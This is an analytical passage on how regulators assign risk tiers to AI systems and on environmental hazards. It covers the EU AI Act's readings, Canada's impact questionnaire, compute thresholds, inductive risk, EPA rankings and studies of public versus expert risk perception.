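| System | Probability | Severity | Expected risk | Tier with a cut-off of 0.8 for expected risk | Tier with a cut-off of 100 for severity |
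|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| B | 0.001 | 500 | 0.5 | Not high-risk | High-risk |

The regulators agree on every measurement but put the systems in opposite tiers. Imagine that A often wastes an applicant's afternoon and that B, very occasionally, gets an innocent person jailed. Anyone who thinks B is obviously worse has a reason to reject the expected-risk rule, or at least the severity figures. On those figures, one wrongful jailing is as bad as 250 wasted afternoons, and many people would reject that ratio. If the severity of B's harm were 1,000, B would also score 1.0 and both systems would be high-risk.

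Ranking harms by severity is not enough to calculate a tier. If the analyst knows only that jail is worse than a wasted afternoon, the severity of B's harm could be 300 or 3,000. Its expected risk would then be 0.3, below the cut-off, or 3, above it. A coarse scale with a number for each step makes multiplication possible again, but people have to agree on the numbers.

Gasiola and colleagues think the Act makes most sense on what they call a severity-first reading. A regulator who takes this approach first asks how severe a system's possible harms are, and estimates probabilities only for systems above some threshold of severity. This is attractive in practice partly because estimating probabilities takes considerable resources. The order matters because a regulator who began with probability and dropped every system below 0.1 would discard system B without considering how severe its harm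 was.

They argue from the text of the law that legislators did not use expected risk, which would give a low score to a very severe but very improbable harm. Article 5 bans some practices without any test of probability. For example, it bans live facial recognition by police in public places, and none of the exceptions depends on showing that errors are rare. They also cite the structure of the high-risk tier. Annex III first lists uses where the harm could be severe, and only then can a provider use Article 6(3) to argue that significant harm is unlikely in its own case.

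They add that severity alone can't determine a system's tier, because the Act also considers what the system is for. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work but makes exceptions for medical and safety uses, which may intrude on the worker just as much. On their full account, a regulator weighs the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, how far the rules would reduce the risk, and what the rules would cost companies and authorities. The regulator then picks the lightest tier that leaves an acceptable balance.

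As a reading of the finished law, this explains the bans better than expected risk does. It is less convincing as an account of how the legislators thought, since they bargained over the entries, and a pattern in the result needn't reflect a method. Under a severity-first method, nobody would estimate the probability of small harms to very many people, as in the social media example, unless somebody had already decided to count the accumulated harm as one event. Setting the severity threshold is also a judgement about what is acceptable, made before anyone has measured how often the harm occurs. Gasiola and colleagues accept that the choice of method is political, though they argue that some methods protect fundamental rights badly.

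### Risk hacking

A provider that wants a low tier can exploit each of these choices without making a false statement. It can count harm per use, run too few tests to detect any, report the low end of the range, and pick a unit in which the harm looks small. Gasiola and colleagues are particularly worried about the frequentist option, because a company that collects no data observes no harm and can report a probability of zero, and therefore zero risk. Regulators may prefer a higher tier, since it gives them more power to inspect.

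One remedy they suggest is to require estimates under several interpretations at once. The chatbot's maker would have to print "one in a million per conversation" next to "almost certain within a year", and readers could see how much the probability depends on how the event is defined. The extra estimates would cost money, which would be hardest on small companies, and regulators would still have to decide which figure determines the tier.

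Gasiola and colleagues argue from incentives, which are clear enough, but they don't document a provider that has hacked its tier. Few cases could exist yet, because the duties a provider would want to escape haven't started for Annex III systems.

### Whether people put the same system in the same tier

Lists are supposed to spare most people this calculation. Researchers can test whether the lists produce the same tier for everyone, and the results so far are mixed.

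Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, gave descriptions of eight AI systems to 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of whom had a legal background. Each participant sorted four systems into the tiers of the 2021 draft Act using the relevant articles, then sorted the other four with a decision tree, a chart of 20 questions that leads to a tier. Four of the eight systems were obvious cases that the draft covered, such as a chatbot, and the other four came from research on difficult cases.

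The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. By the usual standard, 0.8 is satisfactory and anything below 0.67 is too low even for tentative conclusions. For the obvious systems, alpha was 0.32 without the tree and 0.44 with it, while for the difficult ones it was 0.23 without the tree and 0.09 with it. The tree may therefore have led participants to agree slightly more on the obvious systems and less on the difficult ones.

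The sample is too small to say much about the tree. On the obvious systems, for instance, accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, or from 21 correct answers out of 32 to 23. The general finding is harder to dismiss, because agreement was far below 0.67 in every condition. In the law's favour, the draft was less clear than the final version in places, and participants spent only about a minute and a half on each system. A company's lawyers would take longer and probably agree more.

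The tree's first question was whether a system could significantly harm fundamental rights and EU values. One of the difficult systems measured a lorry driver's fatigue and played a sound to keep the driver going for longer. Some participants thought this violated human dignity and put it in the prohibited tier. Others thought it would benefit drivers and employers, and called it high-risk. Several participants with a background in ethics tended to classify everything as prohibited. The participants had all read the same description, and more technical detail would not have resolved their disagreement about what matters.

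*Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2024), a study of facial recognition, found much higher agreement. A language model generated 138 uses of the technology and assigned each a risk level under the AI Act. Three compliance experts labelled 18 of them and the researchers labelled the other 120. The humans agreed with the model on 90% of the uses, well above the roughly 44% expected if both sides had assigned labels at random in the proportions that the researchers reported. In the 14 disputed cases, the model called the use low-risk, while the humans thought the description gave too little information to decide.

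That figure compares a language model with a group of people who had reached a consensus through discussion, so it doesn't show how often two people would agree independently. The uses were also easier to classify than those of Hanif and colleagues, who chose half their cases because they were hard. Each use's description specified the purpose, the domain, the user and the people affected, and the Act covers biometric systems in some detail.

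For *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) built an online questionnaire based on the final Act. They had 78 employees of one large company, who had a practical reason to get the answer right, use it to classify AI systems. Most participants brought a different system, so the study can't measure agreement, but it does show which parts were difficult. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 had difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those named the question about whether EU product law required an outside body to check their product. In an earlier round with observers present, employees struggled with the term "safety component". Several also considered possible misuse of their system when they reached the bans, although the question was about its intended use.

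Some of these difficulties can be resolved. Anyone can look up the relevant product law to see whether it requires an outside check, and the Commission can define "safety component" more tightly, as legislators did in 2026. A definition can't resolve the dispute over the lorry driver in the same way. If the Commission ruled on fatigue alarms, everyone would then give the same answer, but only because the Commission had made the judgement for them.

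### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government relies more on arithmetic than the EU does to set a tier. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments rather than companies. Before using software to make or assist an administrative decision about someone, such as on a visa or a benefit, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire run by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat.

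The questionnaire has about a hundred questions, most of them multiple-choice, and each answer carries points. The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, its impact and the data. They include how easily someone could reverse the effects and how long the effects would last. The points from these questions add up to a raw impact score. Points from other questions, about consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, add up to a mitigation score.

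The raw score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies. Level I covers scores up to 25%, level II up to 50%, level III up to 75%, and level IV everything higher. The tool deducts 15% from the raw score only if the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points.

Suppose a department's benefits software has a raw score of 56%. That puts it at level III, where a human has to make the final decision on a claim. If the department has 80% of the mitigation points, its final score is 56 × 0.85 = 47.6%, and the software drops to level II, where it can make the decision alone. With 79% of the points, it would stay at level III.

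The mitigation cutoff produces some odd results. A system with a raw score of 58% and just enough mitigation to qualify for the reduction drops to 49.3%, which puts it in level II. A system with a raw score of 52% and a mitigation score of 79% stays in level III, although its raw score is lower and its mitigation score is almost as high. With enough mitigation, even a system with a raw score of 88% can drop from level IV to level III.

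Many of the mitigation questions ask whether the department has a documented process, such as one for testing data for bias. That is easier to verify than whether the process works. A department can therefore earn its deduction with procedures that haven't yet protected anyone, which makes risk hacking possible. Departments also answer the questions about their own systems, but the directive requires them to publish the results, so journalists and advocacy groups can at least challenge doubtful answers.

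Officials at the Secretariat set the points. They developed the tool in the open, with comments from academics, civil society, other institutions and people inside government, and have revised it several times. That is a generous consultation by the standards of public administration, but the people consulted already knew the subject and chose to reply. Visa applicants and benefit claimants don't seem to have had a comparable part in deciding, for example, how many more points an irreversible decision should carry than a reversible one.

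Once the answers are fixed, the tool is procedurally objective, much like the inference guidelines that the American committee proposed in 1983. Outsiders can even look up how many points each answer gets in the public code. But the number of points for an irreversible decision reflects a judgment about how much irreversibility matters. A department that asks citizens what they think of its software gets mitigation points for doing so, but on a scale that citizens didn't set.

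### The computing threshold

The AI Act applies a single numerical threshold to general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. Under Article 51, a model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legislators presumed this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). The developer of such a model has to notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

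Engineers can estimate the total with a rule of thumb. Training a standard model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, it takes 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

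The computing threshold makes this the easiest tier in the Act to calculate. A developer knows the figure before training starts, and two engineers with the same records will agree on it to within a small margin. A developer can contest the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other evidence, such as test results or the number of users.

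But the public can't repeat the calculation, because developers mostly keep the figures secret for competitive reasons. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that outsiders had been overestimating its figures. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier of what AI can do. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes the later stages of training, and calls it bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring computing power. A reply points out that the strongest models may have used more, because the claim is only about "most" models.

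Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. This undermines any fixed computing threshold. If a model takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train today and better methods halve the requirement every year, then three years from now a developer could train an equally capable model with 5 × 10^24 operations. That is half the EU's threshold, but the model would be no safer. As computing gets cheaper, more developers of unremarkable models will also exceed the threshold.

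Anthropic's figures are more relevant to a higher threshold, the 10^26 operations used in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Anthropic described that number as a starting point when it supported the law. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish now says this threshold alone may miss capable models. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to bring more Claude models under regulation and to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic is arguing for a rule that would burden it, which makes its claim about the threshold somewhat easier to believe. McCandlish also says regulators should consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run.

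The EU's computing threshold is already at the level Anthropic wants for the American one. The EU's 2026 amendment changed the articles on either side of Article 51, which contains the threshold, but didn't change the threshold itself. The Commission can change it by delegated act but doesn't appear to have done so.

Pretraining loss is a measure closer to ability. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers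 teach a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so a developer could make a model considerably more capable without changing its loss.

Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would not settle where to draw the line. No experiment identifies 10^25 operations, or any particular loss, as the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to leave unregulated. The legislators chose a round number, which was a reasonable start and easy to enforce, but counting operations precisely does not show whether the number is right.

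### How sure to be before calling a system high-risk

Whoever assigns a tier has to do it on incomplete evidence, and will sometimes be wrong. The philosopher Richard Rudner thought that this alone was enough to bring values into science. His 1953 paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* contains the classic argument from inductive risk:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
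2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is a value judgement.
6. Making value judgements is therefore part of a scientist's job.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. We would demand much stronger evidence for the first, because a mistake would kill people.

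For tiers, the fourth step has an exact form. Let p be the probability that a system really is dangerous enough to belong in the high-risk tier. Let M be the cost of missing a dangerous system and F the cost of a false alarm, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Leaving the system out of the tier has an expected cost of p × M, and putting it in has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The high-risk label is the better choice when

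p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, "high-risk" is the right label whenever p is above 0.1. If the two errors are equally bad, it is right only when p is above 0.5. Two agencies that agree that p is 0.3 can therefore give opposite answers without either making a scientific error. For the CV-ranking tool, a false alarm first burdens the maker with paperwork, while a miss harms rejected applicants, so the maker and the applicants are likely to propose different ratios.

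Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 by rejecting the first premise. He argued that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything. They can report that p is 0.3 and leave others to decide what to do. He pointed out that people may use one hypothesis for many purposes. A batch of polio vaccine may be safe enough to give to animals but not to children, so no single standard of proof would suit everyone who relies on the work. This is an attractive model for risk tiers. Experts would publish a probability, and a parliament or a citizens' jury would choose the ratio of M to F.

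Rudner had anticipated something like this. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, so the same problem arises for the probability itself. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. That seems right for an individual scientist's beliefs, but it is less helpful to an agency, because an agency has to settle on a figure and publish it.

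The stronger reply is that value judgements enter before anyone has a probability to report. Heather Douglas argued this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), partly from studies of dioxin. Between 1978 and 1990, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers, some of them borderline, on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist classifying a doubtful growth risks unnecessary regulation if she calls it malignant and leaving people exposed if she calls it benign. Her choice is hidden in the tumour count and carries over into any probability calculated from it. In Douglas's view, scientists can use values to decide how much evidence to demand, but not as a substitute for evidence.

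Auditors of AI systems face the same problem. Suppose an auditor reviews 1,000 women whom the CV-ranking tool rejected. Fifteen were clearly qualified and ten were borderline, perhaps because they had the right experience in a different industry. The tool's error rate is 1.5% if the borderline candidates don't count and 2.5% if they do. If the line between tiers is at 2%, the auditor's idea of a qualified candidate determines the tier.

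She could report both figures. The philosopher Gregor Betz defended value-free science in 2013 on roughly these grounds, arguing that scientists can hedge their claims until no reasonable person would doubt them. Reporting a range works well for a single choice, and it is close to what Gasiola and colleagues recommend. With ten such choices, the range may include every tier, but the law still requires one. Someone then has to narrow the range, and the consequences of error become relevant again.

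Jeffrey's division of labour also requires two parties, one to estimate and another to decide. But a provider that claims an exemption under Article 6(3) both estimates how likely its system is to cause significant harm and decides whether that likelihood is low enough. It also bears the cost of compliance if the likelihood is too high. The Act gives neither the provider nor the authorities that supervise it a figure for how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm.

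## US environmental hazards that officials and the public ranked differently

In 1986 Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked his staff to compare how much harm was done by the problems the agency handled. It had never compared them all, because Congress had passed a separate law for nearly every problem as it came to public attention. The staff's ranking differed so much from the public's worries that judges, psychologists and philosophers were still arguing twenty years later about which of the two a government should follow.

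### How 75 officials ranked 31 problems

For EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 managers and specialists spent nine months ranking environmental problems. They divided the field into 31 problems, such as indoor radon, pesticide residues on food and abandoned hazardous waste sites. Four groups each ranked the problems for a different kind of harm: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and damage to "welfare", which included haze and corroded materials. They did not combine the four rankings, so they did not have to weigh one kind of harm against another, such as fish deaths against cancer cases.

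The groups deliberately left many factors out of their rankings, including how far anyone could control a risk, what benefits came with it, whether people had chosen it and whether it was fairly distributed (Morgenstern, 1987, *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*). They also considered only the harm that remained under existing controls. Some problems therefore ranked low because the agency was already spending heavily on them, so a low rank was not in itself a reason to spend less.

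The groups relied more on guesses, and less on calculation, than they had expected. For example, they had reasonably good data on about 30 of the hundreds or thousands of hazardous air pollutants. Those 30 might have accounted for a small part of the problem, or for the worst of it if EPA had studied the worst chemicals first.

The cancer group ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals joint first. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, and the group estimated that it caused 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancers a year. The group estimated only 250 cancers a year among workers, but that figure covered four of the more than 20,000 substances they might encounter. Inactive hazardous waste sites ranked eighth, with about 1,000 cancers a year, a figure extrapolated from 35 sites to about 25,000.

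The group therefore ranked a problem with an estimated 250 cancers above one with 1,000, because it assumed that most of the workers' cancers were missing from the estimate. It treated uncertainty the opposite way for the ozone layer, which it put in the second category because its projection of 10,000 additional skin cancer deaths a year by 2100 was so uncertain. Both decisions are defensible, but each involved choosing which error to risk, like the pathologist's decision about a doubtful tumour.

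The ranking also depended on how the group drew the boundaries between problems. Most of the cancer risk from inactive waste sites came from drinking contaminated groundwater, yet drinking water ranked below the sites because its estimate covered only contaminants detected in public supplies. If the group had counted all contaminated groundwater as a drinking-water problem, drinking water would have moved up. The ranking was informed judgement and lacked procedural objectivity. The group's members admitted that they could not defend it on purely scientific grounds and that other people might have ranked the problems somewhat differently.

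### What the public worried about

In EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), Frederick Allen, an EPA official who had served on the task force, compared its results with Roper Organization polls conducted between 1984 and 1986. He ranked 15 hazards by public concern. *Comparing perceptions of risk* gives the share of Americans who called each problem "very serious" in a later poll, in March 1990.

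| Problem | EPA task force, 1987 | Place among 15 hazards, 1984–86 polls | "Very serious", March 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium to low overall; inactive sites 8th for cancer | 1st (as "chemical waste disposal") | 66% |
| Indoor radon | Joint 1st for cancer | Not on the list | 17% |
| Other indoor air pollution | Joint 4th for cancer | 10th (as "indoor air pollution") | 22% |
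| Global warming | Top group for ecosystems; no cancer risk identified | 15th | 48% |

Allen thought the public had less information than the task force, but also that the two had answered different questions, because the task force had ignored whether a risk was familiar, voluntary or controllable. Waste sites are intrusive, nobody nearby chose them, the groundwater can stay polluted for a very long time, and there is usually a company to blame. But indoor air pollution comes from familiar and useful products, and it's hard to blame anyone for it.

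He added that lay people tend to think about risks to themselves, while experts think about society, but his own figures don't fit that very well. In the Roper polls, 76% of people called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their health. Most of those worried about waste must have been worried for other people, or about what it showed about the companies responsible.

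EPA's priorities were closer to the polls than to its experts' ranking. GAO, Congress's auditor, attributed this partly to the dozen or so environmental laws that EPA administered, which left it little freedom to move money towards larger risks.

### The 1990 review and the state exercises

Thomas's successor, William Reilly, wanted science to have more influence. He recalled in EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991) that Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan had warned him not to let the agency "become transported by middle-class enthusiasms". Reilly had asked EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, to review the 1987 ranking. The board set up a committee of 39 people from universities, state government, industry and public interest groups.

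EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990) praised the officials' attempt at a ranking but criticised its 31 categories, which followed the agency's laws and mixed pollutants, their sources and the people exposed to them. The committee of outside experts also thought the data too poor for a full ranking, so it named only some problems as relatively high-risk. For ecosystems, these were habitat destruction, species extinction, ozone depletion and climate change, while groundwater pollution was in the low-risk group. For human health, they were outdoor air pollution, chemicals at work, indoor pollution (including radon) and contaminated drinking water. The committee therefore agreed with the officials on radon and climate change.

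The committee wanted the government to direct its resources at the greatest risks. It also wrote that subjective values always will and should influence rankings, and that public perceptions of risk often include ideas of justice and equity that the government has to protect. It told EPA to balance those perceptions against the science but didn't say how.

States and cities tried to do the balancing by bringing in more people. Hammitt, in *Comparative Risk Analysis* (1997), reports that all ten EPA regions and several dozen states, municipalities and other jurisdictions carried out rankings. The state and local ones relied more on industry, environmental groups and interested residents. Vermont used its exercise to look for a shared view of its problems, and Louisiana used one to get opposing interest groups talking. In general, people who had reviewed the evidence and discussed it reached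 judgements quite different from the polls. This suggests that many poll answers are first impressions, although people who volunteer for a committee probably differ from poll respondents to begin with. (Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later developed a more controlled method for this kind of informed ranking.)

### What lay people and experts meant by risk

Psychologists had been studying the same disagreement since the 1970s. For *Rating the Risks* (1979), Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked four groups to rate 30 activities and technologies by the risk of dying across American society. The groups were 40 members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), 30 students, 25 business club members and 15 professional risk assessors. Participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item that seemed twenty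 times as risky got 200.

The League members and the students rated nuclear power the riskiest, while the experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays 7th, and the League ranked them 22nd. The experts' ratings had a correlation of about 0.92 with the best available estimates of annual deaths, close to the maximum of 1, compared with about 0.62 for the League's ratings.

When League members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest item, they were mostly thinking about a catastrophe. The researchers had asked them to estimate how many people each hazard killed, to check whether lay people simply didn't know the death tolls. They gave nuclear power the fewest deaths of any item in an average year, but many of them expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, which an annual average doesn't show.

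In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues also asked people to rate each hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether it kills many at once. Several of these ratings were correlated, so the researchers used factor analysis to reduce them to a few underlying dimensions. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes the results of a larger version of the study. The first factor, dread, combined lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The second, unfamiliarity, covered hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' risk ratings were only weakly related to either factor. Researchers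 have since asked the public to rate AI in similar ways.

Fifteen experts is a very small sample, and the factors are correlations, so some people may call a hazard dreadful because they have already decided it is dangerous. Still, Hammitt found signs of the same habit among experts in 1996, when 56 participants at a conference on risk, mostly professionals and students in the field, sorted 24 risks into high, medium and low. Of these participants, 62% rated car accidents high and 4% rated airline accidents high, roughly in line with the number of deaths from each. Hammitt had no matching survey of the public, so his comparison with lay opinion is informal.

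### Error or values

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, saw the public's rankings mainly as mistakes. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he argued that public alarm leads Congress to write rigid laws, that agencies then apply them with very cautious assumptions, and that the results alarm the public further. One of his examples was a waste dump in New Hampshire that was already mostly clean. Children could have eaten small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. The remaining dispute was over whether to spend another $9.3 million to raise that number to 245 days, although the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer proposed a small, prestigious group of civil servants, insulated from politics, who could move resources from small risks to large ones across agencies.

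In *Risk and Reason* (2002), the law professor Cass Sunstein argued that people judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples and, once frightened, neglect how unlikely it is. Some of his evidence came from the same psychologists. When Lichtenstein, Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues asked people in 1978 how many Americans died from each of 41 causes, people overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimated less dramatic ones such as diabetes. Sunstein wanted experts and cost-benefit analysis to have a larger role. He thought a democracy should respond to people's values but not to their factual errors.

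Slovic's own research led him to a different conclusion. He agreed that lay people make errors, but he thought their idea of risk was richer than the experts' because it included things that a death count leaves out. One of these is whether the risk is voluntary. Fischhoff and Willis set out the ethical case for giving involuntary risks extra weight. People exposed against their will may have had no influence over the conditions that created the risk, and they often get less in return.

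The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, in *Risk and Rationality* (1991), added that experts have biases too. She cited a comparison showing that failure rates at operating reactors fell outside ranges that the experts in an official American reactor safety study had been 90% sure of. She argued that when the evidence is uncertain, the people who would suffer from a mistake should have a say in which mistake to risk. Slovic and two colleagues found in 1992 that industry toxicologists thought chemicals less dangerous than other toxicologists did. EPA's specialists suspected themselves of the bias that Sunstein saw in the public, warning in the ecological volume of the agency's *Unfinished Business* that visible issues may "float to the top" when a group ranks by consensus with little data.

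Dan Kahan, another law professor, criticised Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), written with Slovic and two others. They argued that people accept or dismiss evidence of danger partly according to their idea of a good society. People who value individual enterprise tend to doubt that industry is dangerous, while people who resent inequality tend to believe it is. Insulated experts would therefore, in their view, settle disputes about how to live while appearing to settle technical ones. Sunstein replied that a factual mistake is still a mistake when its cause is cultural.

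### Radon and the case for lay error

The evidence on radon supports Breyer and Sunstein on the facts, because officials were right that it was a large risk and the public had underestimated it. In 1999 a National Research Council committee estimated that radon contributed to 15,400 or 21,800 American lung cancer deaths a year, depending on the model, which is around the top of EPA's 1987 range or slightly above it. Those estimates relied heavily on studies of miners, but in 2005 Sarah Darby and colleagues combined 13 European studies of radon in homes, with 7,148 lung cancer patients. They found that the risk of lung cancer rose by about 16% for every 100 becquerels of radon per cubic metre of air.

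Values may explain part of the public's calm about radon. Peter Sandman, who studied risk communication, described how thousands of people in New Jersey protested in 1986 against a plan to bring in soil contaminated with radium, which gives off radon. Meanwhile, many homeowners in the region were ignoring natural radon in their basements. People can reasonably be angrier about a risk the government imposes than about a natural one, and most radon deaths are among smokers, whose own choices contribute. But people who don't know that they have radon at home can't have accepted the risk, so their unconcern, at least, came from ignorance rather than values.

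Breyer's remedy is less convincing for radon than his diagnosis. No company puts natural radon into houses, and the cancer group noted that the problem didn't suit conventional regulation. Insulated officials could rank radon first, but they would still have to persuade millions of people to test their homes.

### Waste sites and the case for values

Waste sites are a better test for Slovic and Shrader-Frechette. EPA estimated that inactive sites caused 1,000 cancers a year and radon caused 5,000 to 20,000. Ranking the two equally on cancer alone would mean counting each cancer from a waste site as 5 to 20 times as bad as one from radon. Some people might accept a ratio like that for a harm that a company imposed on its neighbours. Hammitt cites a survey in which people would pay more to avoid a 4-in-a-million risk of HIV from a blood transfusion than a 300-in-a-million risk of hepatitis,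 but HIV was then the deadlier infection, and people are often insensitive to such numbers. Nobody asked the Roper respondents whether they would accept a ratio of 20, so their ranking can't show that they would.

The public had grounds for thinking the risk from hazardous waste unfair. In 1992 EPA's Environmental Equity Workgroup reported that racial minorities and people on low incomes were disproportionately exposed to hazardous waste facilities, although it called the evidence limited. The 1987 ranking could not reflect this unequal exposure because it counted each cancer case the same, regardless of who got it.

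Later research partly supported both sides. James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi examined 150 sites for *Calculating Risks?* (1999) and found that at most of them the clean-up cost more than $100 million for each cancer case it would prevent. This strongly supports Breyer's complaint about spending. But in 2011 Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti compared births near waste sites in five states before and after clean-up, using families slightly farther away as a control. Clean-up reduced birth defects by roughly 20 to 25%. This is only one study, but it suggests that the public was right to suspect a harm that wasn't counted in the cancer figures. EPA's group on other illnesses was supposed to consider such harms, but it had no accepted method for assessing them.

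A concern for fairness would not justify the pattern of spending either. Viscusi and Hamilton found that politics influenced the clean-ups, and that communities with higher voter turnout tended to get stricter ones. Public pressure was therefore an unreliable way to protect people with little power.

### Global warming and the role of culture

The officials were right about global warming, but they ranked it high because of its effects on ecosystems rather than a count of deaths. The cancer group could identify no risk from it, while a separate group that considered ecosystems gave weight to effects that were worldwide and perhaps irreversible. The 1990 committee argued that some threats are so serious, and recovery from them so slow, that a government should act on incomplete evidence, as if paying an insurance premium. Catastrophe and harm to future generations also make lay people dread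 a hazard, so in this case the experts used the broader idea of risk that Slovic attributed to the public.

Allen had predicted in 1987 that people would rank warming much higher if they knew more about it. The 1990 poll, in which nearly half called it very serious, seemed to support this, though the two polls asked different questions. But in a survey of 1,540 American adults published in 2012, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues found that people who scored higher on science and numeracy were slightly less worried about climate change on average. Higher scores went with more concern among people with egalitarian and communitarian values, and with less concern among those with hierarchical and individualist values. Kahan was right that culture shapes how people judge this risk, and that more information may not produce agreement. Sunstein's reply also holds, because the amount of warming that a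 tonne of carbon dioxide causes doesn't depend on anyone's values.

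## How the public's ratings of AI compare with the law and with experts

EPA officials and the American public answered different questions about environmental hazards, so it was hard to tell how much they disagreed. Researchers studying AI have tried to avoid this problem, some by asking lay people about the same uses that the AI Act sorts into tiers, and others by giving lay people and experts the same questionnaire.

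### Forty-eight systems and three tiers

Lima, Gasiola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, made the most direct comparison with the law. (Two of them, Gasiola and Zufall, also helped develop the severity-first reading of the Act.) The team began with 158 possible uses of AI, which two members with legal training sorted into the Act's tiers, dropping any they could not place clearly. Of the 48 systems on the final list, the Act prohibits 10, treats 26 as high-risk and leaves 12 in the minimal-risk tier. Leaving out the borderline cases made the test fair, because legal ambiguity can't explain a mismatch between the public's ratings and the Act.

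The participants came from online panels in Germany, France, Spain and the United States, with quotas for age and gender. The number of participants is 1,421 in the paper's abstract but 1,413 after exclusions in the methods section, with no explanation for the difference. The smaller figure is the right one for the results, because it equals the sum of the four country totals and matches the 5,652 ratings in the analysis, at four per person. Each system received about 118 ratings. A fifth of the participants had some background in computing, including nearly a third of those in Spain, so the sample was probably more technical than the general public.

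Participants first read the Act's definitions of an AI system and of risk, and the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't pick out the right definitions afterwards. Each person then saw one-line descriptions of four randomly chosen systems, with uses such as summarising books or deciding which employees get promotions. They rated the risk that each system posed to ten rights, including health, data protection and a fair trial, and to three values: democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The scale ran from 0 (no risk) through 3 (moderate) to 6 (extreme). Finally, they chose whether to ban each system, regulate it "in some way" or leave it unregulated.

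On average, respondents saw moderate risk almost everywhere. Of the thirteen areas, they thought data protection was the most threatened, at 3.76, and the environment the least, at 2.57. They rated prohibited systems as riskier than minimal-risk ones in every area except intellectual property, but the largest gap, for liberty, was only 0.67 of a point. Their ratings of prohibited and high-risk systems never differed by more than 0.27.

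Lima and colleagues reasoned that people who saw risk as the Act does would have rated prohibited systems about 6, high-risk ones 3 to 5 and minimal-risk ones 0 to 2. This benchmark is demanding because software that reads pupils' emotions can deserve a ban without posing an extreme risk to the environment or intellectual property.

The answers about regulation differed even less between tiers. These are the average shares implied by the researchers' statistical model:

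| Tier under the AI Act | Ban it | Regulate it "in some way" | Don't regulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-risk | 8.5% | 80.9% | 10.6% |
| High-risk | 13.6% | 80.2% | 6.2% |
| Prohibited | 17.6% | 77.0% | 5.4% |

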